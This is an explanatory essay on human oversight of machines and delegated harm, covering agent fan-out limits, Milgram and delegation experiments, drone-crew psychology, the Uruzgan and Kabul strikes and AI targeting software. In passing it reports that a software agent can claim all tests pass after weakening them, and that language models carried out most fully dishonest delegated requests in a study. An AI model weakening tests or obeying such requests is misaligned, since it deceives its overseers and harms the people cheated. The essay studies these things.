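The fan-out formula uses averages and assumes that machines need help at different times. If all five machines in the first example stop together, the last one waits two minutes while the overseer deals with the other four. Software agents that run on the same language model are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and so are cars with the same software, as Waymo's school bus recall suggests. A robotaxi company that hires enough remote assistants for an average hour will have too few when a fault affects the whole fleet. Small quirks in individual agents might also compound into system-wide failures, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). When agents share a fault, though, one corrected instruction may sometimes be enough to fix them all.

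The formula also gives every machine and every minute the same weight. An overseer with twenty agents may have nineteen correcting spelling and one that can delete customer records. The overseer should attend to that one first, but has to know which one it is. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger. A commander who spends seconds on each proposed target would also appear, under the formula, to have more capacity than one who spends an hour.

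Errors that never raise an alert are the hardest to account for. Neglect time ends when performance becomes unacceptable, and someone has to be able to tell when that happens. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that is quickly approaching its target but heading into a dead end. Similarly, a software agent can report that all tests pass after it has weakened the tests.

In the corrected formula, an unnoticed error counts as endless waiting, which would reduce capacity towards one machine. Capacity estimated from real records would instead look high, because the machine appears to be working well and its neglect time looks long. Cummings and Mitchell could measure unnoticed problems because they had written the simulation and knew when a drone needed help. An employer has no such record, so people have to find silent errors by inspecting some of the work that no alert has flagged,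 which leaves them less time to run more machines.

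## Are people readier to do harm through a machine?

Some overseers let harm happen because they have lost track of events. Others choose it, or accept it to get something done, and moral distance may make that easier. Moral distance is a weakened sense of the people one's actions affect, or of one's own part in affecting them. It can arise because the victim is far away or because someone or something else carries out the act. Most experiments test only one of these causes.

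### Distance from the victim

Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one series, Milgram brought the learner progressively closer to the participant over four versions of the experiment, with 40 participants in each.

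| Position of the learner | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only when he pounded on the wall | 65% |
| In another room, with his voice audible | 62.5% |
| In the same room | 40% |
| In the same room, with the participant pressing his hand onto a shock plate | 30% |

In Milgram's experiments, hearing the learner's voice made almost no difference to obedience, but sharing a room with him cut it by more than a third. In the most famous version, participants also heard the learner without seeing him, and 65% continued to the end, according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's variations, with 740 participants in all, and found that obedience was affected by physical proximity to the learner, how directly the participant acted on him, and how close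 their relationship was.

These variations changed more than distance. A learner in the same room could look back at the participant, and Milgram thought this made it harder to go on. A person watched through a drone camera can't see the operator. In the closest variation, participants also had to use physical force on the learner instead of just pressing a switch.

In a study described in Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested the effects of physical distance and presence separately. They showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up ladybirds, and gave each student ten of the insects in plastic capsules. The students had to kill at least two and could kill all ten. The machine was fake, and no insects died. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others saw and heard it over a video link. Half of the remote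 students believed it was in the same building, and the other half believed it was on the far side of the country.

Students who operated the machine remotely killed more insects than those in the room with it. Students who believed the machine was across the country did not kill significantly more than those who believed it was in the building. The study could have missed a small effect of the extra distance, and killing an insect is a poor stand-in for killing a person. Still, the result suggests that being absent matters more than how far away one is. It gives little guidance on drone crews who watch the same people for hours before a strike.

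### Passing on an order

In 1974 the psychologists Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann split the role of Milgram's participant in two, so that one person passed on the experimenter's order and another pressed the switch. Among participants who passed on the order, 54% continued to the highest voltage, compared with 28% of those who pressed the switch. Similarly, when Milgram had earlier given participants a minor task and had somebody else press the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

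Milgram proposed that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of another person's will. Many psychologists now doubt this. Whatever the right explanation is, it may not fully apply to someone overseeing a machine. Kilham and Mann's participants passed on the experimenter's order, so they could think of themselves as messengers. A brigade officer who relays a target is in a similar position, but a developer who gives a software agent its task is the source of the order.

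Distance from the person giving orders reduced obedience. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone, only about one participant in five went to 450 volts. Some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him that they were obeying. People in a chain of command can thus soften a harmful order. Software carries out such an order as given unless its makers have designed it to refuse.

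### Delegating for gain

Milgram's participants gained nothing by hurting the learner, but economists have studied what happens when people can profit by delegating. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010) had people repeatedly divide money between themselves and a passive recipient. Some made the division themselves, and others hired an agent to do it. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Nobody had to ask an agent to be selfish, because the agents wanted to be hired and a person who wanted more money could choose one who gave less away.

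Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) added the option to punish. One participant could choose between a fair and an unfair division or delegate the choice to a second participant, who also profited from the unfair one. Those who lost out could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. They punished mainly whoever had made the unfair choice, and participants delegated more often when punishment was possible. People can therefore delegate to escape blame as well as to avoid feeling guilty.

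*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that people avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. This runs against the argument that blame might return to a machine's owner because the machine cannot absorb punishment as a human delegate can.

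### The sense of agency

Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. They often measure it indirectly, through judgments of time. If a person presses a key and a tone follows, the person tends to judge the gap between the two as shorter than it was, an effect researchers call intentional binding. The gap seems longer if something else moved the person's finger. Researchers take weaker binding as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

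Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012) used this measure in a flight simulator. Participants had to avoid other aircraft with four levels of help from an autopilot, from none to full automation. Binding weakened as the autopilot did more, and participants also reported feeling less in control. Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2018) set up a small chain of command in which one person could order another to give a third a painful shock. Binding was weaker in people who gave or followed orders than in people who chose and acted for themselves. Perhaps nobody in such a chain feels fully in control of the outcome.

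Researchers dispute this measure. Marc Buehner found binding even when a machine rather than the participant pressed the key, and argued that binding results from seeing one event cause another. If he is right, weaker binding could mean only that participants saw a looser causal connection, which would be accurate in a chain of command. These studies also measured how people experienced an act, not how willing they were to commit it. They suggest one way automation could make harm easier, but do not show that it does.

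### Rules, training data and goals

The most direct evidence on willingness comes from 13 experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. The main task, used in hundreds of studies of cheating, has participants report the result of a die roll and earn one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. Everyone's ten rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

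In the control condition participants made the reports themselves. In the other three they instructed a simple program to make them.

| Condition | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated what the program should report for each of the six faces | about 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly dishonest or always six | about 50% |
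| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The percentages were nearly the same in two studies, with 597 and 801 participants. Delegation was compulsory in one study. In the other, about half of those given the choice delegated, whichever form of instruction they had.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort of acting dishonestly. People like to think of themselves as honest, and someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" can hardly avoid seeing that this is a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit asks for the same lie without spelling it out, so they can more easily deny, to others and to themselves, that they asked for it.

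The 15% figure for honest participants depends partly on how the researchers defined honesty. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so 14% of people turning it at random would have been classed as honest. But the dial clearly increased cheating. Random choice would also have put only 14% of people at the "maximize profit" end. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the researchers' own summary, reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated to the fullest extent, which is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial. The result also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

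Two other features may have widened the gap. The computer displayed each roll, so people who reported their own results knew the researchers could identify a lie, and people tend to report more honestly in this version of the task. A dial with a position marked "maximize profit" may suggest that the researchers consider profit an acceptable goal.

The drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules surprised the researchers. Deniability does not explain it well, because these participants had to state every false report. Perhaps having the program submit the reports, instead of submitting them themselves, was enough to cause the drop.

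A supplementary study produced results similar to those of Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber. Participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

### Instructions in plain language

Because people direct software agents with sentences rather than dials, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a human agent and once for a language model. Participants reported that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the 84% to 88% with the dial. There was no evidence that participants asked the machine to cheat more often than they asked the human.

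Independent readers judged 40% of the instructions to be at least partly dishonest. Most of the difference came from instructions they took as requests for partial cheating. Some writers may therefore have used vague wording to ask for dishonesty they did not admit to, though the readers may also have been too suspicious.

A second task tested cheating that had a victim. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and people who read the instructions could not detect it. Two percentage points would be a large sum across a national tax system, as Köbis and colleagues note, but the effect is much smaller than the one from the dial.

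These tasks were simple enough to describe completely in a sentence or two. An instruction such as "bring down the number of open complaints" leaves more for a software agent to decide, because the agent could either solve the customers' problems or close their complaints unread. Though it is in plain language, such an instruction may be closer to the dial than to the instructions in the experiment.

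Köbis and colleagues also tested whether the recipients would obey. Human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax task, although they earned a bonus for complying. OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93% in the die-roll task and 61% in the tax task. Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also mostly complied. A message forbidding false reports, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates are mainly of historical interest, but the findings about human agents are less likely to become outdated. Many of these agents gave up money to avoid cheating for someone else, and an employer who replaces such people with software loses that check unless the software also refuses.

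### Deciding in advance

Other experiments found that people behave better through a machine. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch (2019) gave participants a simulated car and a choice about its air conditioning. Leaving it on made the participant more comfortable, while turning it off was better for the environment and so for everyone. In the first experiment 96 people played in groups of four for ten rounds. Half chose each time the car stopped, and the others programmed the car's choices beforehand. Those who programmed it turned the air conditioning off more often, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*

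Four further experiments brought the total to 1,225 participants. Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the effect persisted when people could reprogram the car during the game, and when the choice had nothing to do with cars. Gratch had expected the opposite, because people often become more selfish when they act through human intermediaries. He suggests in *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) that people give more weight to fairness when they have to think their choices through beforehand.

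De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had tested this idea earlier, in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (2018). They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 20 lottery tickets and neither gets any if the other rejects the offer. They also used a version in which the proposer keeps their share either way. Across both games, people offered an average of 7.2 tickets through an agent they had programmed and 6.4 when they played directly. The difference was small and only just statistically significant.

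They then gave 300 people an unfair offer of two or three tickets. Participants who played directly accepted it 60% of the time, while those who had programmed an agent accepted it 45% of the time. A further group, who had no agent but had to state in advance which offers they would accept, accepted it 46% of the time. The difference therefore came from deciding in advance rather than from using a machine. In a related experiment, people who used an agent felt more distant from the other player but were still less willing to accept an unfair division.

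These agents did only what their owners had specified. The studies show that people can make fairer choices when they set a machine's behaviour beforehand, but they do not show what happens when the machine also decides how to carry out the task.

Good intentions can also lead to worse results when people give up the chance to adjust. Terrucha and colleagues put 460 people into groups of four and gave each person 40 coins. Each group had ten rounds to put 80 coins into a shared account. If it failed, its members had a 50% chance of losing everything they had kept. Some participants chose their contributions round by round, while others set up a program beforehand and could not change it during the game. Those who used a program contributed in more of the rounds, but 42 of their 71 groups reached the target in the first game, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played directly. Many of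 the groups using programs overshot the target or fell short of it, because their members could not respond to the running total as people playing directly could.

The groups with programs recovered better from failure. When all the groups unexpectedly played again, members of failed groups who had used programs raised their contributions much more than members of successful groups. In an earlier experiment with a similar game, delegation improved group success as well as cooperation (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*). That experiment had larger groups and a 90% risk of loss, which may explain the difference in results.

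### Deniability or planning?

These findings may be compatible if deniability makes people behave worse and planning ahead makes them behave better. There is direct evidence for both effects. Everyone who delegated in the die-roll task gave instructions in advance, so planning cannot explain why people with a dial cheated more than people who wrote rules. Using a machine cannot explain why people became stricter about fairness in the ultimatum game, because they did so even without an agent.

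The explanation does not easily account for the behavior of people who wrote rules for the die-roll program. They considered all six cases beforehand and had to state each answer openly, so they should have been at least as honest as people who reported their own rolls. Instead, about five times as many of them cheated. Hardly anyone cheated in the control condition, so planning could not have increased honesty much, but that does not explain why it fell.

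In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 741 people to imagine an important negotiation, such as buying a house. Some imagined programming an agent to negotiate for them, and others imagined doing it themselves. They then rated how willing they would be to use tactics such as misrepresenting their goals, withholding information or feigning anger. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to deceive averaged 4.17 with an agent and 3.86 without. This difference appeared even though people made their choices in advance and approved the tactics explicitly.

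The difference was small and appeared mainly among less experienced negotiators, and the negotiation was imaginary. In a later experiment with real money, one session against a tough computer opponent made people more willing to have their own agent deceive. What people tell a machine to do may therefore depend on how others have recently treated them, as well as on the form of the instruction.

In De Melo and colleagues' negotiation experiment, participants sold mobile phones to a buyer who made consistently poor offers. Only 23% of those who had trained an agent reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly, and the agents' final demands were higher. De Melo and colleagues see this as a refusal to accept unfair treatment, but it could equally mean that people bargain harder when they do not have to face the other side.

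The type of temptation may explain some of the disagreement. Air conditioning in a hot car is most tempting at the moment of choice, as is a small sum of money that is lost if refused, so deciding early weakens the temptation. A false report or a bluff in a negotiation is a calculated gain, which can look just as attractive the day before. This explanation would fit most of the results, but none of these experiments tested it.

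If the benefit comes from careful planning, it should be absent when a machine takes over a decision that the person hasn't planned. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people drive small robotic cars towards each other over the internet, so that somebody had to give way. Without assistance, drivers learned to take turns. Automatic braking made them more likely to give way, but automatic steering, which avoided the collision for them, stopped them from taking turns at all. Drivers with automatic steering hadn't planned how to treat the other person and didn't have to deal with them in the moment.

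Giving a software agent only a goal partly resembles both the dial and the steering. The person sets the goal in advance but does not have to consider what the agent should do in each case, so it leaves room for deniability without requiring much thought about other people. Having the agent propose a plan and wait for approval would show the person more of those cases. These experiments did not test whether this would make people more honest, and any effect would depend on their reading the plan.

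## What do drone crews see, and how does it affect them?

In the ladybird experiment, people killed more insects when they were in a different room from them. Drone crews can get to know their victims in a way those participants could not, because a crew may watch a man for weeks before killing him. Most research on drone crews concerns two American aircraft, the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. People control these drones and their weapons throughout a mission, so the crews' experience shows how distance affects people who delegate very little to the machine.

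### A strike from start to finish

*Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* (Sixta Rinehart, 2026) explains that a crew near the war zone launches a Reaper and then hands control to a second crew, usually in the United States. The first crew takes control back for the landing. One reason for this arrangement is the satellite link, which adds a delay of a second or two between a pilot's command and its visible effect. That delay is too long for correcting the aircraft's path just above a runway. At altitude the aircraft can hold its own course, but the second crew always sees the ground as it was a moment earlier.

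The pilot, a commissioned officer, flies the aircraft and releases its weapons. A sensor operator, who may have joined the air force straight from school, points the cameras and the laser that guides a missile. A mission intelligence coordinator exchanges information with analysts elsewhere. British crews also work with an authorising officer, according to Peter Lee in *The Distance Paradox*. Lee, a British researcher in politics and ethics, observed two Royal Air Force squadrons and drew on 90 interviews with Reaper personnel and people close to them.

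The pilot cannot decide alone to fire. If friendly troops are nearby, a controller on the ground usually gives the crew the target's position and clears the attack. If the target is a particular person, intelligence analysts, senior officers, military lawyers and sometimes politicians may have agreed on the choice beforehand. Pilots start seeking permission much more often than they fire. Lee reports that in some conditions only one attempt in five or six ends with the crew firing, and that crews often hold fire because civilians are too close.

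In July 2016 Lee sat behind a sensor operator who was guiding a missile onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the half minute or so the missile took to arrive, then exclaimed that his heart was beating out of his chest. Because this type of missile follows the operator's laser, the operator can in principle steer it away if a bystander appears, though the signal delay uses up some of the few seconds available.

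After a strike, the drone crew keeps watching to assess the result. They may see relatives recover the body, and sometimes they watch the funeral. The crew of a fast jet has usually left by then.

### What the cameras show and leave out

Accounts differ on how much detail drone crews can see. Sixta Rinehart writes that they can zoom in until the strike site appears about ten feet away. Lee compares their best view to that of First World War pilots, who fired at each other from about 100 yards. The level of detail depends on the aircraft's height, the weather and the camera, so both may be right about different missions.

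Zooming in also removes the surroundings from the picture. Infrared cameras work at night but show differences in heat, so the crew can't see the colour of clothing, and a warm patch of ground can look like an object. The crew sees people from above and normally can't hear them, so it can follow a man's movements for days without learning what he says to anyone.

### The claim that distance makes killing easy

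The political scientist P. W. Singer argued that drone crews are disconnected from the wars they fight. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, saw drones as the latest in a series of weapons, from stones and arrows to bombers, that let people kill from farther away. In his view, distance helps fighters overcome their fear of being killed and their resistance to killing.

Coeckelbergh (2013) explains the reasoning behind this claim in *Drones, information technology, and distance*. In close combat, each person sees the other's face and fear, and can recognise a vulnerable human being. Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who wrote about the psychology of killing, argued that this makes killing extremely hard. A bomber crew sees a burning city but none of the people in it. If a drone's screen similarly shows people only as dots, the crew may feel as if they are playing a video game.

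The claim also affects who deserves blame. Following Aristotle, Coeckelbergh says that people are fully responsible only if they act freely and know what they are doing. A crew that experienced a death only as a dot disappearing would not fully know what it had done. But ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who could have found out, and a crew with hours of video and a radio often can check, though sometimes there is too little time. Some ethicists therefore go too far in concluding that it would be unreasonable to hold a crew responsible if it saw only a dot.

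The historical argument has another weakness. For most of the history of weapons, greater range also meant a worse view, so it is hard to know whether the distance or the worse view made killing easier. Drone crews can see a great deal from very far away.

### Empathy through a screen

Coeckelbergh's main objection to the claim that distance makes killing easier is that drone crews spend most of their time watching people. They see them eat, work and play with their children, form stories about them, and may come to see them as similar to themselves, which Coeckelbergh calls "empathic bridging". He quotes a CIA drone operator who never knew whom he hit when he dropped bombs from aircraft, but now saw the dead carried out and the women weeping. Coeckelbergh suggests that surveillance technology built to help people kill may therefore make them more reluctant to kill.

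He took his examples from press interviews, and he concedes that empathic bridging does not seem to stop operators from killing. The interviews are good evidence against the claim if an "easy" killing is one that leaves the killer unaffected. But they provide little evidence about whether killing is easy in the sense that people are ready to do it, because most of the interviews are with people who fired.

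Lee's interviews support the first half of Coeckelbergh's argument. Lee's "distance paradox" is that Reaper crews are farther from their targets than any aircrew before them, yet see them in more detail than bomber crews did. One sensor operator, a school governor, returned from a three-day school trip and eighteen hours later was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded, unable to intervene. A pilot described learning when a man ate and drove to the mosque, then watching his wife and children receive his body.

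Two crew members independently told Lee that they had reached a point where they could no longer fire at a human target, even a lawful one. One had had to choose between two fighters because a single missile could not hit both, and he asked himself what right he had to decide which would live. At the other extreme, a very experienced crew member said he felt "absolutely cold" during a strike. Lee thinks most people fall between these extremes.

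Empathy can also make people more willing to shoot. Many crew members see themselves as guardians of the troops or civilians below, and some find it hardest when a strike does not go ahead and an armed man stays free to hurt someone. A crew that cares about people on the ground still has to decide whom to protect and from whom, which depends on correctly interpreting what it sees on screen.

### The health evidence

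If killing by drone had no emotional effect, crews should have few symptoms of trauma. The best-known test of this is a 2014 survey by Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, reported in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*. In the survey, 1,084 US Air Force drone operators rated how much each of 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had troubled them over the past month. Such symptoms include unwanted memories of an event, avoiding reminders of it and being constantly on guard. Forty-seven operators (4.3%) reported a pattern that met the symptom criteria for PTSD. Published rates for troops returning from deployment ranged from about 4% to 18%.

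The estimate depends heavily on the scoring. Using a stricter threshold of at least 50 points out of 85, Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014) found in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* that 1.57% of participants had high levels of symptoms. The two papers almost certainly describe the same survey, since the response rate was 49% in both and the numbers of participants differ by only ten. In a 2010 survey with the same threshold, the figure was 5%. The decline may not mean that crews' health improved, because the earlier researchers handed out paper questionnaires in person and the later ones used a website.

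Operators named too few staff, extra administrative work, rotating shifts and long hours as their main sources of stress. In the analysis of the 4.3%, people who worked more than 50 hours a week were over twice as likely to meet the criteria, as were those who had been in the post for more than two years. Both links weakened and became statistically uncertain when the researchers accounted for age, rank, shift pattern and other factors. The researchers did not ask what anyone had seen on a mission. A quarter of the participants had served in combat before they joined a drone unit, so some of the symptoms may have had nothing to do with drones.

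A later US survey, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), did ask about events on missions. It covers 715 people who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time through their drone work, of whom 6.15% met the symptom criteria. The researchers used a newer questionnaire and left out people without such exposure, so this was not necessarily an increase from 4.3%. The risk was higher among people who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders, and among those who had more often felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death, whether or not anyone had anticipated the danger.

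British operators reported a different mixture of problems. Phillips, Sherwood and colleagues (2019), in *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, found no probable cases of PTSD, but 30% had milder symptoms likely to affect their work. Forty-one percent reported potentially hazardous drinking, and 70% said psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning. The operators were at no greater risk of mental health problems than other groups in the British forces, though comparable studies had not measured impaired functioning in the same way. Like the Americans, they complained most often about working hours and shifts.

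*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used medical and personnel records instead of a survey to compare 2,856 drone operators with the rest of the army's enlisted soldiers, 678,548 people in all, between 2012 and 2014. The operators had a 34% lower risk of a PTSD diagnosis after the researchers adjusted for age, combat experience and other differences. However, army operators mostly do reconnaissance, and many of the other soldiers had fought on the ground.

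### Guilt and moral injury

Moral injury may be a better condition to look for first than PTSD. It is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs, so it could affect a person who was safe throughout. Doctors originally associated PTSD with fear and helplessness, and a crew in Nevada is in no physical danger.

*A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, presented August 2026) analyzes responses from about 370 Air Force drone personnel. Participants reported how often they had seen 16 kinds of combat event through their work and answered questions about moral injury. Events that involved noncombatants or a sense of responsibility had the strongest links to moral injury. Overall, the link between combat events and moral injury was about twice as strong as the link between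 moral injury and support from colleagues and leaders. People who felt supported by their leaders were less likely to feel betrayed.

Part of this connection may come from the questionnaire, because the moral injury scale measures exposure to betrayal and to acts people consider wrong. Someone who has watched more civilians die is likely to score higher on witnessing wrongdoing, even if they have recovered well. Colon Rivera and colleagues ran 128 overlapping analyses, so the general pattern deserves more confidence than any single result. That pattern is consistent with the 2019 survey, in which shared responsibility for bystanders also predicted symptoms.

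Neither study can establish whether the distress came first. A distressed person may remember more disturbing events, or feel more responsible for them, than a colleague who saw the same video.

### Who the studies miss

About half of the operators invited to the 2012 survey did not answer. Chappelle and colleagues point out that distressed operators might have been especially likely to take part or to stay away. If none of the non-respondents had symptoms that met the criteria, the rate among everyone invited was about 2%. If they were twice as likely as respondents to have such symptoms, it was about 6.5%.

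Those who do answer may understate their symptoms. The survey was anonymous, but commanders sent the invitation, and a mental health problem can threaten a flying career. Medical records don't rely on survey answers, but they miss anyone who doesn't seek help. A review of Air Force records found PTSD in fewer than 1% of drone operators. In the army study, drone operators were 35% less likely to have been screened for PTSD, which could mean that they were healthier or that doctors were not looking for it. Among soldiers who were screened, operators' scores did not differ significantly from those of other soldiers.

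Surveys of serving crews also miss people who have left the job. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that those with the most morally injurious experiences may be more likely to quit, which would make heavy exposure look less harmful than it is. Tennies (2019) reports that some intelligence analysts who had supported remote operations still had nightmares, insomnia or depression up to three years after leaving the military. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders a new study of the mental health of drone crews and analysts, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. The study would be most useful if it followed the same people before, during and after their service.

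### Uruzgan: how a wrong story survived

The health surveys do not test whether crews understand what they are watching. A crew can watch for hours and become more confident in a mistake, as happened before the Uruzgan strike of February 2010.

During the night, three Chinook helicopters escorted by an AC-130 gunship had brought American special forces and Afghan soldiers to search for insurgents, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). When vehicles appeared on a road some miles away, the soldiers suspected an attack. At 5:31 the gunship's commander warned that he was nearly out of fuel and could stay at most five more minutes unless he had a target to fire at, according to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. After the gunship left, the soldiers relied mainly on the Predator crew for information about the vehicles.

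The military later released a transcript of the crew's conversation. At one point the pilot thought he saw a rifle. The camera operator answered that it might only be a warm spot where a man had been sitting, and the pilot said he had been hoping to make out a rifle. Image analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported at least one child near a vehicle. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to call out children than rifles.

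The analysts typed their assessment to the drone crew in Nevada, who radioed a summary to a controller with the troops, who passed it to the ground commander. Along the way, the child came to be described as an adolescent. The controller replied that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous, and by then someone whose presence had been a reason to hold fire was being described as a possible fighter.

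The troops also believed that the convoy was trying to get round their flank, so even a change of direction could look like part of an attack. In fact the three vehicles were carrying 30 civilians, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. The investigating general called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* says he found that two children had been seen before the strike and that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians.

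Coeckelbergh expects people who watch others for a long time to make up stories about them. This crew did, but their story was about insurgents, and they fitted each new observation into it. Long surveillance gives people more chances to notice a mistake, but also more observations they can use to defend it.

The command posts shared the blame, and the US Air Force (2010) statement on the investigation also referred to problems with communication and experience among special operations forces. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) uses the case to question whether the laws of war are enough to protect civilians. The people involved asked about weapons, ages and hostile intent, as those laws require, but got the answers wrong.

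### Kabul: the same error under more pressure

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. The military expected another attack and followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Journalists later concluded that containers the military had taken for explosives probably held water.

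Military leaders first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake in September. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the missile launch. The strike team missed the child, who was hard to see for anyone not looking for one.

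### Distress and judgement

Surveys measure how people feel weeks or years after a strike, when they know more than they did at the time. Jamie, a mission intelligence coordinator whom Lee interviewed, took part in a strike on a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives. The strike killed several civilians, and he watched for hours as people removed the bodies. He called it an "awful nightmare". His distress is good evidence that he cared about the victims, but it doesn't show whether he could have foreseen their deaths. A person can also suffer after a justified strike, or after watching an atrocity that nobody could have stopped.

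Calm is equally hard to interpret. The crew member who felt cold during a strike told Lee that he had followed the rules of engagement. A Reaper pilot quoted in E-International Relations' *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare* thinks being out of danger helps crews communicate and make good decisions. Three times, he told a controller on the ground that he was uncomfortable taking a legal shot, and each time the controller held off.

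How crews act on their doubts is better evidence of their judgement than how they feel later. The US Air Force officer Joseph Campo interviewed more than a hundred people from Predator and Reaper units, and 22 of them described stopping or delaying a strike because something seemed wrong. In another case, a controller under fire gave a crew his own troops' position as the target, and the crew noticed and corrected him. Nobody could intervene in this way after the United States fired cruise missiles at Osama bin Laden in 1998. The missiles flew for hours towards a place he had decided not to visit.

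These accounts show that a remote crew can exercise judgement up to the last moment, but not how often crews do so. They come from people who remember intervening, and whose belief that civilians would otherwise have died is hard to check. The interviews include no count of the times when a crew had reason to object but stayed silent. A fair test would compare strikes that crews questioned with strikes they did not, and establish who was on the ground in both cases.

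Tiredness may link a crew's health to its judgement more directly than guilt does. Even among the operators who did not meet the criteria for PTSD, 32% had at least moderate trouble sleeping, and lack of sleep impairs attention and reasoning. Exhausted crew members could miss a child at the edge of the picture even if they cared about children as much as ever.

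## What does a commander decide when software proposes the targets?

A Reaper drone crew may watch one man for weeks before anyone asks permission to kill him. Targeting software instead searches data about many people or places, proposes those that fit a pattern, and leaves an officer to accept or reject each one. The officer starts with the software's conclusion and may have little time to examine the evidence for it.

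The best-known account of this change comes from the war in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), before October 2023 Israel allowed assassinations only of people it had assessed thoroughly and found to be senior members of Hamas. Intelligence officers quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* recalled that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser had to sign off on it. One of them said that the new software, at its peak, listed 37,000 people as potential targets.

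### From data to strike

Armed forces call such software a decision-support system. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, divides these systems into descriptive ones, which collect and organise data; predictive ones, which estimate probabilities; and prescriptive ones, which recommend a course of action. A person can still give the final approval with all three, but what that person can check depends on the type.

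| Step | What happens | What the approver can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensors, intercepted messages and older records fill a database | The age and origin of a record, if the display shows them |
| Proposal | Software detects an object or rates a person, and ranks the results | The result, but often not the reasons for it |
| Review | An analyst compares the proposal with other intelligence | Whatever there is time and permission to open |
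| Approval | An officer weighs the military gain against the expected harm to civilians | The estimate of who is nearby, and how old it is |
| Strike | A crew or a weapon carries out the attack | Whether the scene has changed, given a live picture and a way to stop |

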